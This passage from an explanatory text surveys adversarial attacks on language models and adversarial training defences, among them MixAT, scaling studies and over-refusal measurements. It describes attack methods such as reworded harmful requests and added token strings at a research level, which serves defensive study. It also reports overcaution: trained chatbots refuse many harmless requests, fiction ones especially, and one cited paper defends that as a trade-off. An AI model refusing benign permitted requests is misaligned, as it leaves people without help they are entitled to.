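E(x) is the list of embeddings for the text x. Perturbing these embeddings is the same problem as perturbing an image, so PGD works again. Some methods instead perturb the numbers passed between later layers of the network. Dékány and colleagues estimate that the method from *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), which perturbs embeddings, costs about $20 for the same model. The perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text an attacker could type, so the model may still fail on real altered text.

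MixAT combines two kinds of attack by rewording a harmful request and then perturbing the embeddings of the reworded version. As with images, it has to generate new examples as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues instead trained a Llama 3 model on a fixed set of examples made against the original model, the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%.

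A chatbot's reply has no single correct label, so the training loss has to spell out which replies are wanted:

$$L = \log P(\text{harmful reply}\mid \hat{x}) - \log P(\text{refusal}\mid \hat{x}) - \log P(\text{good answer}\mid u)$$

Here x̂ is an altered harmful request and u is an ordinary one. Lowering this loss makes the harmful reply less likely, the refusal more likely, and good answers to ordinary requests more likely. Without the last term, a model can get a low loss by refusing everything.

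### Text classifiers of different sizes

Text classifiers are easier to study because their answers are either right or wrong. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues turned language models into classifiers for six tasks. Two tasks were recognising spam emails and recognising positive film reviews, and two were based on people's judgements of how helpful or harmless chatbot replies were. The other two were artificial tasks, deciding whether two strings match and whether one word is longer than another. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

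The attacks added a short string of tokens to each text. Howe and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which for a classifier is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones. It converts directly into accuracy under attack:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

A spam filter with 99% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 10% keeps 89.1% accuracy.

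Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no clear difference.

Adversarial training helped at every model size. In each round, the program altered 200 texts to fool the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from unaltered data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas image classifiers lose accuracy on unaltered images. The test was also milder in one respect,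 because the attacker could only add tokens and had to leave the original text intact.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness, but more computation overall because each round required more. They were also more robust to some attacks that differed from those in training. Howe and colleagues trained the spam classifiers with the extra tokens at the end of the email. When the attacker inserted them nine-tenths of the way through instead, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. A limit of ten extra tokens is therefore a different threat model for each position where they can be inserted, unlike an ℓ∞ budget, which covers every pixel.

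When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attack succeeded more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend.

### The computation needed for a fixed target

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used data published by Howe and colleagues to study how much computation a fixed level of robustness requires. Canale registered the analysis and the decision rule in October 2026 or earlier, before examining any outcomes, which left little room to choose a method afterwards because it gave a favorable result.

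The main analysis covers spam classifiers in eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights, with two runs per size. For each run, Canale added up the computation used for training and finding attacks until the attack success rate fell to 10% or less and stayed there at the next test. Clean accuracy had to stay within 2 points of its starting value.

All 16 runs met the target. The computation C grew with the number of weights N as

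$$C \propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computation. Pretraining, in which the model first learns from a large general collection of text, takes about ten times as much computation for a Pythia model ten times as large, because every size trains on the same amount of text. As a share of pretraining, the computation needed for the target fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

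The true exponent may be higher. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest only five, and they strengthened the training attacks more slowly for the small models, which probably overstated the compute those models needed. The four smallest models all had the same schedule, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to show whether the different schedules lowered the estimate. The exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, which is consistent with compute growing more slowly than model size. The largest model here is tiny by current standards, and the test attack ran for a fixed number of steps, which a real attacker could exceed.

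The result also depends on training with a strong attack. When the training attack picked its tokens at random, no model of any size met the target on any of the four tasks, and the lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. As with one-step training on images, training against a weak attack left the models vulnerable to a stronger one.

### When the harm isn't a wrong answer

An attack on a spam filter succeeds when the filter misclassifies a message, so accuracy under the worst allowed attack measures both security and usefulness. The same is true of the classifiers that screen messages to and from chatbots, as long as the test includes both harmless and harmful messages.

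A chatbot that an attacker leads into giving harmful instructions can still answer everyone else's questions well, just as a classifier that leaks its training data can still be useful. A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. One number therefore can't measure both usefulness and resistance to attack.

Evaluators therefore also need to measure helpfulness and over-refusal, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines as denying a query that sounds harmful but is benign. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that safety classifiers miss over-refusal because they correctly mark a needless refusal as safe, so the paper uses a separate test for refusals.

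How often a model wrongly refuses requests does not predict how often it complies with harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the two rates. Wrongful refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%.

### What chatbots lose

The *MixAT* experiments show that a single figure can be misleading. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B, a chatbot with 32 billion weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, MT-Bench scores the quality of longer answers, and XSTest consists of 250 harmless requests, many of which sound risky.

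| Adversarial training | Attack success | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.1% | 85.4% | 98.8% |
| Reworded text | 100% | 80.8% | 71.6% | 92.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 82.5% | 79.7% | 72.4% | 42.0% |
| Both (MixAT) | 7.5% | 80.7% | 70.3% | 47.2% |

In the attack success column, a harmful request counts as a success if at least one of the attacks works on it, the same worst case per input that AutoAttack uses for images. MixAT does far better by this measure, although the test had only 40 harmful requests, so 7.5% is three requests. The chatbot's exam scores barely changed, but it now refuses more than half of the harmless XSTest requests, and its longer answers are noticeably worse.

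The measured attack success rate depends on how many times the attacker may ask, because chatbots' replies are usually partly random. Dékány and colleagues sent each harmful request to a MixAT-trained model ten times. With more randomness, the average success rate barely changed, but the chance of at least one harmful reply across the ten attempts rose. A single harmful reply should count as a success, unlike a lucky error by a randomised image classifier, because one reply may be all the attacker needs.

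Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to the hardest examples during training. One version of their method reduced the average attack success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 0%, but the model answered only 65% of 40 simple harmless questions. With another version, the attack success rate was 1.25% and the model answered all 40 questions.

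How much a defence seems to reduce a model's helpfulness also depends on which harmless requests are used to test it. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained a Llama 3.1 model of the same size on harmful requests reworded by a second language model trained for the task. They tested it against five kinds of attack not used in training and scored each reply from 0 to 1 according to how specific and convincing the harmful content was. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272. The model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it answered only 44.4% of the XSTest requests. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

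The model answered 96% of the XSTest questions about public figures' privacy but only 8% of those set in games or fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the low rate for games and fiction as a sensible trade-off, because attackers often disguise harmful requests as fiction. That trade-off may suit a bank's customer service chatbot, but it would make the model almost unusable for a novelist.

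Developers can adjust this balance after training, because MixAT leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a separate set of changes that can be scaled up or down before being added to them. In tests on a smaller model, Dékány and colleagues found that applying the changes at between half and full strength gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness. Above full strength, the model began to refuse far more harmless requests.
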